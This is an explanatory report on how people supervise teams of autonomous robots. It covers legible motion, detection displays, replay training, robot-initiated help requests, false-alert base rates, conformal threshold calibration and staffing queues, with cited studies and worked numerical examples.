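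A large team reduces this problem a little, because the supervisor is sometimes too busy to stop a robot she would otherwise have stopped. She may then look back in time to see it brake by itself, and realise that she would have been wrong to stop it.

The participants in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* did not see what their interventions achieved. Each of the 27 watched recordings of one simulated robot exploring four tunnels, and the trial ended as soon as they intervened. The researchers later ran the simulation forward to find out the results. Novices intervened earlier than the others, and the robot did not explore significantly more ground after their help than it did alone. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without human help. Yet the novices who rated their confidence gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced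 operators (6.8) and well above the intermediate group (4.17).

The experienced operators waited longer, so some people evidently learn patience. But there were only five of them, and the analysis treated the 108 trials as independent although each person contributed four, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. These operators had used the simulator for one to five years and may have learned patience by watching robots they were not responsible for rescuing.

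### Motion that shows safety early

A robot can give the supervisor evidence before she has to decide. Roboticists call motion legible if an observer can work out early what the robot is trying to do. McPherson extends the idea to motion that shows a robot has noticed a hazard.

He models the observer as someone running a statistical test. She starts from the hypothesis H₀, "the robot has not noticed the hazard", and weighs it against H₁, "the robot is avoiding it". When she sees the robot take a path u, she compares how likely that path is under each hypothesis:

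Λ(u) = P(u | H₀) ÷ P(u | H₁)

If this likelihood ratio is low enough, she rejects H₀. The robot doesn't know her threshold, so it takes the path with the smallest ratio, which will convince her if any path would.

To calculate the ratio, McPherson assumes that observers expect robots to prefer cheap paths. C₀(u) is the cost of a path to a robot that has not noticed the hazard, counting its steering effort and how far from the goal it ends up. C₁(u) adds a cost for being close to the hazard. A path then becomes less likely as its cost rises:

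P(u | Hᵢ) = e^(−Cᵢ(u)) ÷ Zᵢ

Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to one. Working it out means summing over every path the robot could take, which is impractical for anything that moves like a car. But dividing one probability by the other gives

Λ(u) = (Z₁ ÷ Z₀) × e^(C₁(u) − C₀(u)).

Z₁ ÷ Z₀ is the same for every path, so the robot only has to minimise C₁ − C₀, the cost under the true hypothesis minus the cost under the false one. This takes about as much computing as ordinary planning, whereas an earlier method for cars was too slow to use while driving.

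Suppose a robot is about to pass a parked bicycle and can move up to 3 m to the side. Moving y metres adds a penalty of 2y² for steering and delay, and each metre short of 3 adds a penalty of 2 for closeness. The total is C₀ = 2y² without the closeness penalty and C₁ = 2y² + 2(3 − y) with it.

| Sideways shift | C₀ | C₁ | C₁ − C₀ | 2C₁ − C₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 10.5 |
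| 1 m | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 m | 8 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 m | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A robot that simply avoids the bicycle minimises C₁ and moves over by half a metre. This lowers the observer's ratio by a factor of only e, or about 2.7, compared with driving straight on. Minimising C₁ − C₀ sends the robot the full 3 m, because the steering cost appears in both terms and cancels. To limit this movement, McPherson adds an extra weight α to the true task, so the robot minimises (1 + α)C₁ − C₀. With α = 1, as in the last column, it moves over by 1 m and the ratio falls by a factor of about 7.4.

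McPherson also lets α grow during the trip, so the robot makes its intention clear first and saves effort later. In one of his computed examples, a robot heads for one of two destinations, and the ordinary path takes three times as long as the legible one to move noticeably towards the correct side. In another, a simulated car has to avoid a hazard. Its ordinary avoiding path looks much like the path of a car that ignores the hazard, while the legible path makes the avoidance obvious. (The text and the figure caption put the hazard in different places, which makes the drawing hard to check.)

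Mathematically, this is also close to giving obstacles a wide berth. C₁ equals C₀ plus a penalty S for closeness, so the robot is minimising αC₀ + (1 + α)S. It drives exactly like a robot that weights closeness 1 + 1/α times as heavily, or twice as heavily when α = 1. This may help explain why the robots that doubled the size of every obstacle did so well in the 2018 experiment. Legible robots therefore take detours too. McPherson adds timing to the plain wide berth, since a robot can swing out early and come back in once it has made its intention clear.

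He did not test any of this on people, and the two chapters contain only computed paths. He accepts that real observers probably use shortcuts instead of the full test. His simplified model also leaves out what the observer believed beforehand, even though a supervisor who has just watched one robot hit a bicycle will want more convincing about the next.

Other researchers have tested legible motion with people, with encouraging results. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with a robot arm, in which people found legible movements easier to interpret and worked with the robot more fluently. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), participants shared control with a simulated robot and had to identify the goal the robot had inferred. They were right in 54 of 100 trials when it moved normally, 96 when it moved somewhat more legibly and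 99 when it exaggerated most. Their ratings of the collaboration rose from 4.25 with normal motion to 7.00 with moderate legibility and were 6.95 with the strongest, so moderate legibility may be enough.

Those participants were working with one robot, but a supervisor with ten video feeds may not be looking when the swerve happens. The robot also has to detect the bicycle early to turn early, so late detection causes unneeded interventions here, as it does with fitted robots.

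### Displays of what the robot has detected

Software can draw a box on the supervisor's screen around each obstacle the robot has detected, and a line along its planned route. If she sees a bicycle with no box around it, she knows the robot has missed it, perhaps while it is still 10 m away. She no longer has to predict what the robot will do from its speed. In signal detection terms, the display makes failing robots easier to distinguish from safe ones, whereas training in braking distances mostly moves the point at which she acts.

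*Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024) makes a broader case for such displays. It uses augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the real surroundings, to show where the person's model of a task differs from the robot's. Either model may be wrong, so the display can also help the person correct the robot.

Some controlled evidence suggests that people make better decisions when they can see more of what the automation is doing. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested people who received automated advice about uninhabited vehicles. Information about how the automation worked helped them use its advice more accurately, but information about its confidence did not. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used a similar task, in which 73 students chose the better of two vehicles for each of 150 missions, with lines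 on a map showing the vehicles' routes. The researchers' earlier studies had found a small to medium benefit from greater transparency (d = 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation).

Choosing a vehicle for a mission involves less time pressure than deciding whether to stop one that is already moving. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that experts in practice often supervise automation and intervene when necessary, instead of judging separate pieces of advice, and it urges care with time-critical tasks. In the tunnel experiment, the robot's planned route was always on the screen, and novices still intervened earlier than everyone else. Nobody did the task without the route, so the experiment does not show whether the route helped, but it did not make novices as patient as experts.

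A display also takes attention. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality display for managing a robot team with an interface that only let people drive the robots remotely. On a scale from 1 to 5, people using the display reported more mental demand (3.1 against 2.5), less frustration (1.6 against 2.5) and almost equal overall workload (2.43 against 2.48). The ratings varied widely between people, so the differences may be due to chance. People with the display tended to send the robots to separate areas, while those without it often dealt with one robot at a time. This suggests the extra mental effort went into running the team, but the study compared whole interfaces, so it cannot isolate the effect of showing a robot's plan.

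In the invented team of ten robots, halving the six false alarms per robot per hour would save the supervisor 60 seconds per robot per hour. A display that needs more than one extra second of attention per robot per minute would therefore take more time than it saved. This comparison slightly understates the display's value, because a failure that begins during a one-second glance waits at most a second, while one that begins during a false alarm can wait 20 seconds. Drawing the boxes directly on the video would reduce the extra viewing time, since the supervisor is already looking there.

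A more serious objection is that the robot may be displaying a mistake. If it misses a bicycle, the supervisor can see that the bicycle has no box around it. But if it detects the bicycle and places it half a metre too far to the left, the supervisor sees a box and a smooth route past it, and relaxes. The robot may also mistake wet concrete for pavement and display a route straight across it. Legible motion has the same weakness, because the robot steers around the place where its software locates the hazard, even if that location is wrong.

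Designers can reply that the supervisor should check the boxes against the camera image and treat the route as possibly wrong. If the software draws its detections on that image, she should be able to see a misplaced box, as with the bicycle. This check works less well for wet concrete, which she may not recognise on video either, and a route that looks safe gives her one more reason not to look closely. A company that introduces a display therefore needs to count missed problems as well as unneeded interventions.

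### Training with replays

A supervisor who stops a robot does not see what it would have done otherwise, but replays could help show her. After a shift, she would watch the approach during which she stopped the robot, then a simulation of what it would have done if she had left it alone. The tunnel experiment used this kind of simulation to score interventions, but not to teach the participants.

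*ReplayRCA* (2026) applies the same idea to software agents with AI supervisors. It counts an intervention as a false alarm if the run was going to succeed anyway, and by that measure one supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, raised false alarms on 8 of 25 successful runs. Even in software, the outcome of a run left alone depends partly on chance, and a run is considered a suitable control if it succeeds 80% of the time without help. Replaying events on a pavement is harder because the simulation has to predict what a pedestrian would have done. If it relies on the robot's own record of where the bicycle was, it will also repeat the robot's mistake. An accurate replay would show the supervisor several possible outcomes, including crashes, since seeing only robots that would have coped would just teach her to wait.

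The closest controlled test of training is *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), which involved ordinary recordings. Its 66 participants supervised two simulated ground vehicles while also counting objects in pictures. The vehicles could pass some hazards alone, slowed down at others, and stopped for help at the most serious ones. They also sometimes marked the wrong objects as targets, and participants had to correct these errors.

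After a first trial, an experimenter went over four episodes with each participant, including one where the right response was to leave the vehicle alone. One group watched a replay with coloured outlines for the hazards and the vehicle's state, along with a record of their own steering and pedal use. A second group watched a plain screen recording, and a third only heard a description. Everyone then did a second trial on a new map.

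The combined score for speed and correct marking rose from 8.7 to 10.4. The researchers also paused the simulation and asked questions to test awareness of the situation, which rose from 22 to 24 points out of 30, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Performance improved by an average of 24% with the annotated replay, 16% with the recording and 20% with words alone, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.37). Among 28 people who started with low awareness, the annotated replay seemed to help most, with a gain of 72% against 22% and 42% for the other two methods, but this could be chance (p = 0.10).

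Every group had a review, so practice alone might explain the improvement, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not report unneeded takeovers, missed failures or workload, so the study does not show whether reviews reduce false alarms. Once a participant took the wheel, the replay showed the participant's driving, and even the annotated version could not show what the vehicle would have done without the takeover.

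Instead of using simulation, a company can have supervisors watch real robots without intervening. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes 12 search missions with three or four robots each. Two expert operators alternated between missions in which they could intervene and missions in which the robots explored alone. Safety staff walked behind the robots to stop them before they caused damage. After the hands-off missions, one operator said the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for". An operator also recommended the exercise for newcomers, and recalled an earlier run in which distrustful operators had taken control and caused robots to roll over.

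The operators also learned from the hands-off missions where they were needed. The robots alone found 81 of 96 hidden objects, compared with 90 when an operator helped. One operator watched a walking robot enter some grass and fall, and said he would have steered it away. However, the operators rated their workload higher when they could intervene. The study had only two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, so it cannot show how much a beginner would learn. Better knowledge would not remove every unneeded intervention either, since one operator blamed his urge to step in partly on a bad mood.

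Trained forecasts can also go out of date when the robots change. The operators in Robinson and colleagues' study said that the robots had improved greatly over the previous six to 12 months, but that it had taken time for their trust to increase. If an update lets delivery robots brake harder and therefore later, a supervisor who correctly learned the old braking distance will stop robots that would have braked in time. An update that made them brake less well would be more dangerous, because she would wait too long to step in.

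Before releasing the new software, the company could run recorded approaches through it and show supervisors the ones where the robots now behave differently, which would be quicker than repeating the whole training. Supervisors with a display need less retraining, because the boxes show what the current software has detected, though they would still have to learn which kinds of mistake the new version makes. Companies that change their software every week would have to retrain supervisors every week or keep the robots' braking and turning the same from one version to the next.

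## Letting robots decide when to call the supervisor

Training and displays help a supervisor only if she is looking at the right robot, and with ten video feeds she usually isn't. Each robot could instead estimate its own risk and alert her when the estimate gets too high, so she doesn't have to watch the feeds all the time.

### The case for waiting for a call

Watching robots takes a supervisor's attention even when nothing goes wrong, and each added robot takes more of it. If the robots call her when they need help, she only has to attend to those calls. She also can't mistakenly stop a working robot by underestimating its brakes, because she isn't watching as it approaches an obstacle. The robot's software has information she lacks, such as whether it has detected a bicycle and how different the scene is from those it was trained on.

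Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested requests for help on a real robot. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot as it explored outdoors, while also checking the objects it had detected. They did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from simple rules and one with requests from a learned policy. The rules raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored no new ground in 10 seconds.

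| | No alerts | Simple rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy did significantly better than the rules on every measure in the table except recovery time (p = 0.056). Trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the two.

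The policy learned from 134 simulated missions. It gained points when a request led to help that worked, and lost points when the robot asked for help, got none and made progress anyway. It learned to ask mostly when the robot was unlikely to get further alone, and more often when a person was likely to be able to help.

A request counted as successful if the person helped and the robot then made progress, even if it would have managed alone. The researchers tested whether help made a difference only in simulation, where they replayed 40 situations with and without it and found that help added 7.7 m² of exploration. Participants could also see a map of the robot's progress throughout, so the trial supports adding requests to watching but doesn't show that requests can replace it. There was only one robot, so requests never had to queue.

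### From risk score to human answer

Software updates a risk score as the robot works. In *SAFE* (2025), a small neural network trained on earlier successes and failures computes the score from the internal activity of the robot's control model. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot either abandons the task or asks a person to take over. With several robots, the request joins a queue. The supervisor opens the robot's feed and either helps or dismisses the request, and engineers can use her answer to improve the detector or the robot.

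Each stage of a request for help takes time. *Recova* (2026) describes a system for robots that handle objects, in which an AI model examines camera images to decide whether a person should intervene. The model's median response time is 4.5 seconds. A delivery robot moving at 3 m/s would travel 13.5 m in that time, before its request reached the queue. A small network that reads the internal activity of the model controlling the robot avoids most of this delay.

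*Facilitating Reliable Autonomy with Human-Robot Interaction* (Banerjee, 2021) measures a robot's reliability by the average time between interventions and the average time each one takes. These two averages limit how many robots one person can supervise. At the earlier rate of six 20-second alarms per robot per hour, 30 robots would take up all of the supervisor's time, and the queue of alarms would become too long well before the team reached that size.

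Robots that learn from human answers should call less often over time. ThriftyDAgger (2021), an early method, tried to limit requests during training. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it asks for help in novel situations, where several versions of the robot's control policy disagree about what to do, and in risky ones, where the robot's estimated chance of finishing the task is low. Fleet-DAgger (2022, cited in *ASkDAgger*, 2025) extended this kind of learning to fleets under human supervision.

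Later systems have reduced the human work in different ways. *Recova* adds the recoveries that people perform to the robots' training data. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots learn first from human demonstrations and corrections, and then from their own runs. *HELP* (2026) leaves more of the choice to floor operators, who look after several robots at once and signal when one needs a takeover or a reset. *HELP* argues that constantly observing the robots teaches operators where the robots tend to fail. A supervisor who only answers calls would lose much of that knowledge.

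The supervisor's responses are also imperfect training data, because a rescue doesn't show whether the robot needed help. A detector trained to treat every rescue as a real failure would learn to send false alerts in situations like those where she stepped in unnecessarily.

### Why most alerts are false when failures are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe checks, and one check in 1,000 involves a real failure. In 100,000 checks there are 100 failures, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe checks. Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are correct, or about 1 in 54.

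In general, the share of alerts that are right is

dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p)),

where d is the share of failures the detector catches, f is the share of safe checks it wrongly flags and p is the share of checks that fall on a failure. The table changes one of these at a time.

| Change | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 54 |
| The detector catches every failure | 1 in 51 |
| It wrongly flags 1% of safe checks | 1 in 12 |
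| It wrongly flags 0.1% of safe checks | 1 in 2 |
| Failures are ten times rarer | 1 in 527 |

Catching more failures barely raises the share of alerts that are real, because almost all alerts come from safe robots. The last row is awkward for companies because making the robots more reliable also makes each alert less likely to be real, unless the detector improves too.

An alert that is right 1 time in 54 is still informative, because a robot that has raised one is about 19 times as likely to be failing as a robot picked at random. But there are too many alerts. A robot that checks itself every ten seconds makes 360 checks an hour and raises 18 false alerts. Ten such robots raise 180. At 20 seconds each, these take up the supervisor's entire hour, even if she still trusts them.

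Real checks are less independent than this. A shadow that looks like a kerb may raise the score for several checks in a row, and the software can merge these high scores into one alert. Alerts are also right more often where trouble is common. This probably helped Jiang and colleagues reach 63%, because their robot got into trouble several times in a ten-minute session.

### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

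Engineers can keep false alerts below a chosen rate by using conformal calibration on successful runs. Feldman and colleagues used the same method to learn from a supervisor's stops, but they calibrated on unsafe states, which limited misses rather than false alerts.

To limit false alerts, engineers collect n successful runs that they did not use to train the detector. They record the highest risk score in each and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. If they will accept a false-alert rate of α, they set the threshold at the peak whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The robot asks for help when its score exceeds the threshold.

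The ranking argument used for the stops also applies here, provided that the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and a 5% limit, which sets the threshold at the highest of the 19 peaks. A new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that threshold.

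Because the method uses the peak of each run, the limit applies to the whole run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines it as a cap on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. This is much stricter than the same percentage per check. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of checks, a half-hour delivery with 180 checks would produce nine false alarms on average. With a 5% limit per run, no more than about one successful delivery in 20 would produce any.

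Here is an invented example with nine successful and nine failed deliveries, and a limit of 20%.

| Deliveries | Highest risk score in each, sorted |
|---|---|
| Successful | 0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.34, 0.37, 0.41, 0.46, 0.58 |
| Failed | 0.33, 0.39, 0.52, 0.60, 0.66, 0.71, 0.78, 0.84, 0.91 |

To limit false alerts to 20%, the engineers set the threshold at the eighth-lowest peak among the successful deliveries (0.8 × 10 = 8), which is 0.46. A new successful delivery peaks above 0.46 only if it ranks ninth or tenth out of ten, which happens 2 times in 10. The method doesn't guarantee that it will catch failures, and two of the nine recorded failures stay below 0.46. If every failure had peaked below 0.46, the false-alert limit would still hold, but the detector would catch nothing.

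To limit misses to 20%, the engineers rank the failed deliveries by peak score. The second-lowest peak is 0.39, so the robot calls the supervisor when its score reaches 0.39. A new failure stays below that score, and is missed, 2 times in 10. Three of the nine successful deliveries would raise false alerts at this threshold, and the method doesn't limit that number. As with any threshold, both errors can fall at once only if the scores separate failures from successes better.

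In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested a detector that predicts whether a robot will fail to pick up an object. They calibrated it on examples of failures. When they set it to miss at most 5% of failures, it missed 5% and wrongly flagged 11% of successes. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% of failures and wrongly flagged 4% of successes. They then replaced the detector's risk score with random numbers. The limit on misses still held, but the detector raised alerts in 90% to 95% of safe cases.

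Failures are harder to collect than successes because somebody has to let a robot fail. Engineers can't simply count rescued runs as failures, since some would have succeeded without help. Luo and colleagues need about 20 failures to guarantee a 5% miss rate, and find that about 30 are enough for good results. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by using safe runs as well as unsafe ones, while keeping the limit on misses.

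The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the recorded ones, and it limits only the average miss rate. If a fifth of failures happen in rain, a detector that misses 1% of failures in dry weather and 21% in rain still meets a 5% limit overall. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work look for a guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining. They also warn that the guarantee may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet than to a single driver, because several vehicles may miss dangers at the same time. They found little sign of such clustering in their driving data.

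If conditions change, the ranking argument fails and the limit may not hold. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested *SAFE* on a robot arm that faced new objects and tasks, clutter and different lighting. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that are right. For one control model, *SAFE* scored 0.41, while calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. The 0.41 is an average over nine thresholds, some so strict that they raise few alerts, so *SAFE* probably scored higher at its best threshold.

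Their remedy is to add deliberately disturbed runs, with extra objects or reworded instructions, to the training and calibration data before deployment. This raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, still below 0.73. With a second control model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, while calling every run a failure scored 0.77. The added runs help, but engineers have to guess in advance what will change.

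A company can also recalibrate after every software update or change of season. If it only wants to limit false alerts, 19 successful runs are enough for a 5% limit. Limiting misses requires a new set of failures.

### What recent detectors achieve

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called FIPER that learns only from successful runs. It measures how unfamiliar the robot's camera images are and how much the possible next movements vary when the control model generates many of them. It raises an alert only if both measures stay high over several moments. The researchers tested it in simulation on sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object, and with real robots on folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair.

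| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Average time of first alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies during the run, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |
| Varies during the run, false alerts limited | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Constant, false alerts limited | 59% | 13% | 45% |

The headline result, in the first row, uses the one threshold that the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also chose the length of the time window and the type of threshold by their scores on the same five tasks, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

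Even the other two thresholds wrongly flagged more runs than the limits allowed. The limits ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%, but the actual false alarm rates were 16% and 13%. The tests included altered objects and starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also had only ten successful runs for calibrating the real robots, too few to support a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

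Tests like these contain far more failures than a delivery company would tolerate. At the headline setting, 72% of alerts would be right if half of all runs failed, but only about 1 in 39 would be right if one run in 100 failed.

*SAFE* tackles the harder problem of detecting failures in tasks its detector has never seen. In simulation, the version that did better on new tasks gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time on those tasks and 81% on familiar ones. Guessing would give 50%. The detectors described earlier that read sparse internal features reached about 99% on this measure, but typically raised the alarm after the failure had begun.

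Warning times are the weakest part of this evidence. A supervisor needs to know how many seconds remain between the alert and the last moment when help would work, and none of these results provides that figure. FIPER's 30% measures only how far into the run the alert comes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can have an early average alert time and still be useless, for example if it flags every run immediately.

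### Robots that do not know they are failing

A robot won't call the supervisor about a failure it doesn't detect. FIPER missed 9% of failures at its most generous setting and 28% to 41% with the guaranteed thresholds. It raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's movements are uncertain, so it is likely to miss confident mistakes in familiar-looking places, such as mistaking wet concrete for pavement.

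Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alert when either measure was high. With a constant threshold, this caught 93% of failures but wrongly flagged 57% of successes. With the limited threshold that varies during the run, it caught 98% of failures but wrongly flagged 82% of successes.

Requests could still be better than watching, because a supervisor with many robots misses failures too. In the invented team of ten, a watching supervisor caught 63% to 68% of failures because of false alarms and weak evidence. Suppose ten robots each complete two deliveries an hour, and FIPER's guaranteed setting still catches 72% of failures and flags 16% of successes on the pavement. The supervisor would spend roughly a minute of each hour on about three false alerts, and she would catch about 71% of failures. At the headline setting she would catch about 87%. These estimates favour requests because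 they assume that each flagged delivery raises only one alert and that every alert comes in time.

A watching supervisor who misses a failure because she is busy or misreads the picture may catch a similar one later, but a detector with a blind spot will probably miss the same kind of failure every time, on every robot that runs the software. If nobody watches, the company may not find out until somebody complains. Its records would contain only the failures that the robots reported, so the detector would appear to have missed none.

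Spot checks could reveal some of these failures. Looking at each of ten robots for three seconds every two minutes would take a quarter of a supervisor's time. She would find a robot that has been stuck or lost for several minutes, but a two-second failure would overlap with one of her looks only about 4% of the time. Sudden failures therefore need another safeguard on the robot itself, preferably one that doesn't make the same mistake as the control model. A separate monitor such as *Recova*'s might detect an error that the control model is confident about, but it also relies on cameras and can be too slow.

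The case for ending constant watching is stronger for robots that get stuck than for robots that might hit someone, because a stuck robot is easy to detect and can wait.

### Deciding which robot comes first

When several robots call at once, the software has to rank them. Suppose one robot is stuck in a pothole, another has a 30% chance of rolling into the road within ten seconds, and a third will hit a bicycle in half a second. Ranking by time of call may put the robot in the pothole first. Ranking by likelihood of failure puts the second robot last, although it is the only one where a quick answer could prevent an accident. It would be better to rank the robots by the chance of failure multiplied by the harm that help could still prevent. The learned policy of Jiang and colleagues comes closer to this by predicting whether help will be useful, but they leave competition between several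 robots to future work.

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, modelled a game to find the best order of priority for the player's attention in each minute. The player had eight minutes to supervise simulated robots fetching objects from a building, and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. In an earlier trial, scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight, partly because players sent too many into the building. The model predicted that players with eight robots would gain nearly three points by following the calculated order.

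Twelve people then played with eight robots in three ways. They chose each robot themselves, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a button to let the computer choose. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.609), although the average was lowest when the computer chose. When the computer chose, people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than when they chose themselves, partly because they had to work out what was happening to a robot they hadn't picked.

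The model was also fragile. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one of the player's tasks from 20 seconds to 15 and made the model's predictions less accurate. Crandall and colleagues concluded that computed advice should "guide rather than dictate" where operators look.

The scores alone don't establish this, because highlighted advice did not significantly beat no advice either, and 12 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The better reasons are that the model broke so easily and that people wanted to be able to overrule it. Eight of the 12 liked highlighted advice best and eight liked automatic selection least, even though it lowered their perceived workload. Some said the highlights drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed.

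A queue of requests can also dictate where the supervisor looks, even if nobody intends it to. If the screen shows only the robots that have called, she can't check one that hasn't called but seems to be in the wrong place. Keeping a map of the whole team beside the queue would let her do that and give her some chance of finding a robot that is failing without detecting it.

When there are several supervisors, the software also has to decide which one to call. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a method that assigns each failure to a person based on their skills, past performance and workload. The method did better than random assignment in simulations and a user study. But when one cause makes much of a driverless fleet call at once, some vehicles will have to wait, however the software prioritizes the calls.

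## Adding staff and automatic stops

A company can also accept false alarms from its robots, hire enough people to handle them, and program the robots to stop when nobody is free to help. Driverless taxi companies work roughly this way. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to more requests for help than one of these companies could answer.

### The case for paying for false alarms

Every way of reducing false alarms has drawbacks, and some false alarms will remain. A company can prevent much of the resulting harm by hiring more supervisors, so that someone is free when a robot really fails.

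That can cost much less than a miss. The invented team has 600 false alarms for every real failure, and checking them at 20 seconds each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If supervisors cost $30 an hour, the false alarms cost $100 per real failure, or $300 if the company employs enough supervisors to be free two thirds of the time. A robot that knocks someone over costs far more than $300, but one that gets stuck in a pothole may cost less, so the argument is much stronger for dangerous failures than for inconvenient ones.

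Extra staff also make it safer to step in readily. A company that gives each supervisor fewer robots can keep the low threshold for stepping in that suited small teams best in the earlier example. It doesn't need to know what any of them believes about the brakes.

### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of similar robots that one person can handle effectively. The simplest estimate is

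fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1.

NT is the neglect time, the average time a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far. IT is the interaction time, the time a person needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what to do and give the instruction. Dividing NT by IT gives the number of other robots the person can help while the first works alone, and the 1 adds the first robot.

A robot in the invented team needs 20 seconds of attention every ten minutes, so it works alone for 580 seconds. Its fan-out is 580 ÷ 20 + 1 = 30. Thirty robots would take up all of the supervisor's time, so she could keep up only if each one needed help just as she finished with the one before. As soon as two need help at once, one has to wait, and she has no spare time to catch up.

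A later version of the formula adds the average waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

A robot may wait while the supervisor deals with other robots, works out what is happening after switching to it, or makes the correction. Cummings and colleagues found that including waits cut the estimated number of vehicles per operator by 36% to 67%, according to *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024).

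The waiting time depends on the size of the team, so the formula must use the wait for the team size being considered. The average wait is five seconds with ten robots, which gives a fan-out of 24, and 20 seconds with twenty robots, which gives only about 15. The estimated fan-out matches the team size at about 18 robots, where the supervisor is busy 60% of the time. That workload may be acceptable for robots that get stuck, but it leaves little chance of a quick response to one that is about to hit somebody.

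In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) checked such formulas against the object-fetching game. None of the four methods consistently predicted the best team size, which was four to six robots. The simple formula's estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session that supplied the measurements. Players with few robots kept rerouting any that seemed to behave oddly, so the robots appeared to need more help than they did. Adding wait times to the formula made the estimates steadier, but too low.

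A company that measures its staff's performance with small robot teams may therefore underestimate how many robots they can handle, because it counts unneeded interventions as necessary work. Using the simple formula may instead lead to an overestimate, because the formula ignores waiting. These errors won't reliably cancel. The formula also ignores that the players became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew.

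### Sharing the robots among several people

Suppose ten people supervise 100 robots, and each robot generates six requests an hour, which take 20 seconds each to handle. If each person is assigned ten robots, 33% of requests have to wait, even when a colleague is free. If all ten people share the 100 robots, a request waits only when everyone is busy.

On average, a = 100 × 6 × 20 ÷ 3,600 = 3.33 people are busy. For c people sharing the work, the standard formula for call centres gives the chance of having to wait as

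P = W ÷ (Σ aᵏ/k! + W), where W = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the sum runs from k = 0 to c − 1. With ten people, P is about 0.25%, or one request in 400. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and vary in length around their average.

| Staffing for 100 robots | Requests that wait | Rise in requests that fills everyone's time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people with ten robots each | 33% | 3 times |
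| 10 people sharing | 0.25% | 3 times |
| 7 people sharing | 6% | 2.1 times |
| 5 people sharing | 33% | 1.5 times |

Sharing nearly removes the waits that arise when a few robots happen to need help together, but it doesn't add working hours. If one event triples every robot's requests, all ten people are fully occupied and, on the formula's assumptions, the queue grows without limit. On ordinary days, five people sharing do as well as ten working separately. Cutting the staff to five saves half the wages, but then a 50% rise in requests is enough to overwhelm them.

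The queue can't outgrow the fleet, because a robot that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. It levels off with much of the fleet stopped. Suppose an event makes each of 100 robots ask for help once for every minute it drives. Ten people can give 30 answers a minute, which keeps 30 robots moving. The other 70 are stopped, and each waits about two minutes for an answer.

The company would need about 100 ÷ 3 = 33 people just to handle that many requests without stopping most of the robots, and a few more to keep the queue short. Employing them all year for a few bad evenings would more than triple the wage bill. The company could put staff on call instead, but they may arrive after the streets have jammed. Sharing staff among several cities would help when only one city is in trouble, but not when a faulty software update affects them all.

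### Answering questions is different from watching for collisions

Remote assistance is help given from a distance to a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. Waymo's driverless taxis request it from a remote team when they cannot determine how to proceed, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. The team might advise on whether a lane is closed or whether it is safe to cross a junction.

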